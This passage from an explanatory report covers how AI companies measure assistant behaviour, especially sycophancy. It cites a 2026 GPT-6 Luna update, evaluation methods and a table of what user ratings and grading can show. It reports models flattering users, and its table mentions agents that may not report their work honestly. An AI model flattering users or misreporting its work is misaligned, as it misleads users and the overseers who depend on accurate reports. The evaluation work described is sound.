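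An update to GPT-6 Luna, the model in ChatGPT's free version, shows the opposite gap in reporting. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI made the model's answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. The model's score on HealthBench, a set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100 after adjustment for length. But OpenAI's release note gave no comparative results for flattery, as the site Mixed pointed out, so readers can't tell how much the update reduced it.

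In December 2026, OpenAI described three ways of measuring whether models behave as intended, and user ratings were not among them. The three were fixed tests, monitoring in real use, and adversarial audits, in which AI agents search for bad behaviour. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026), fixed tests cover only known risks, and audits don't show how often a problem occurs in practice. OpenAI considers the combination more convincing than any one method.

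### What ratings are still good for

Ratings are an easy way to find failures. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI wrote in its account of the GPT-4o update, so reading 100 disliked responses should turn up more faults than reading 100 random ones. OpenAI's system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) has a section headed "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users", which suggests that the company now tests new models on such cases. Reviewers should read liked responses too, because successful flattery will be among them.

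Ratings also show whether a correction has made the model unpleasant. If a company reduces sycophancy by making its assistant curt, a sycophancy grader would record only the improvement, but users who dislike the new manner may leave for a more flattering rival. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* observed that even users without AI-related delusions can form strong bonds with a model, and argued that companies should give several months' notice before withdrawing one. Notice addresses the loss of a familiar model without restoring its flattery. If users complain about coldness, Isley and colleagues' two-step method suggests that the company can make the assistant more courteous without changing its verdicts.

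A sensible rule is to reject any version that is worse on the disposition and use ratings to choose among the rest. The company should compare each candidate with a fixed reference model as well as with the current one. With 1,000 graded responses per arm, a true rise of one percentage point in the unwanted behavior will usually look like noise. Ten releases that each add one point and pass will add ten points in total, and only the comparison with the fixed model will show it.

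When user ratings conflict with expert testers' judgement, the company should grade the conversations before deciding. If testers dislike a version that users prefer, the testers may have noticed flattery, or they may just have different tastes. Their impressions are enough reason to investigate, but they don't measure how common the problem is.

The table lists what each kind of evidence can and can't support.

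| Evidence | Can support | Can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs ratings | The users who clicked liked or disliked these responses | Most users were satisfied, or the answers were right |
| Side-by-side choices | These voters preferred one model's answers | The preferred model is more honest or better at admitting doubt |
| Implicit signals, such as rephrasing or continuing | Users acted differently with this version | The reason they did |
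| Retention | More people came back within the period | The assistant was more useful to them |
| Lift in an A/B test | Releasing this version changed the metric | A particular disposition caused the change |
| Surviving code | Users kept the code for that long | The code has no hidden faults, or the agent reported its work honestly |
| Expert testers' impressions | A behaviour deserves measurement | How often the behaviour occurs |
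| Blind grading of a random sample from each arm | How often users encounter the behaviour with each version | The model changed, if the prompts changed too |
| Blind grading of the same prompts replayed through both models | Which model shows the behaviour more often on those prompts | What happens over a long conversation, or in very rare situations |
| Targeted prompts | What the model does in a rare or dangerous situation | How often the situation arises |
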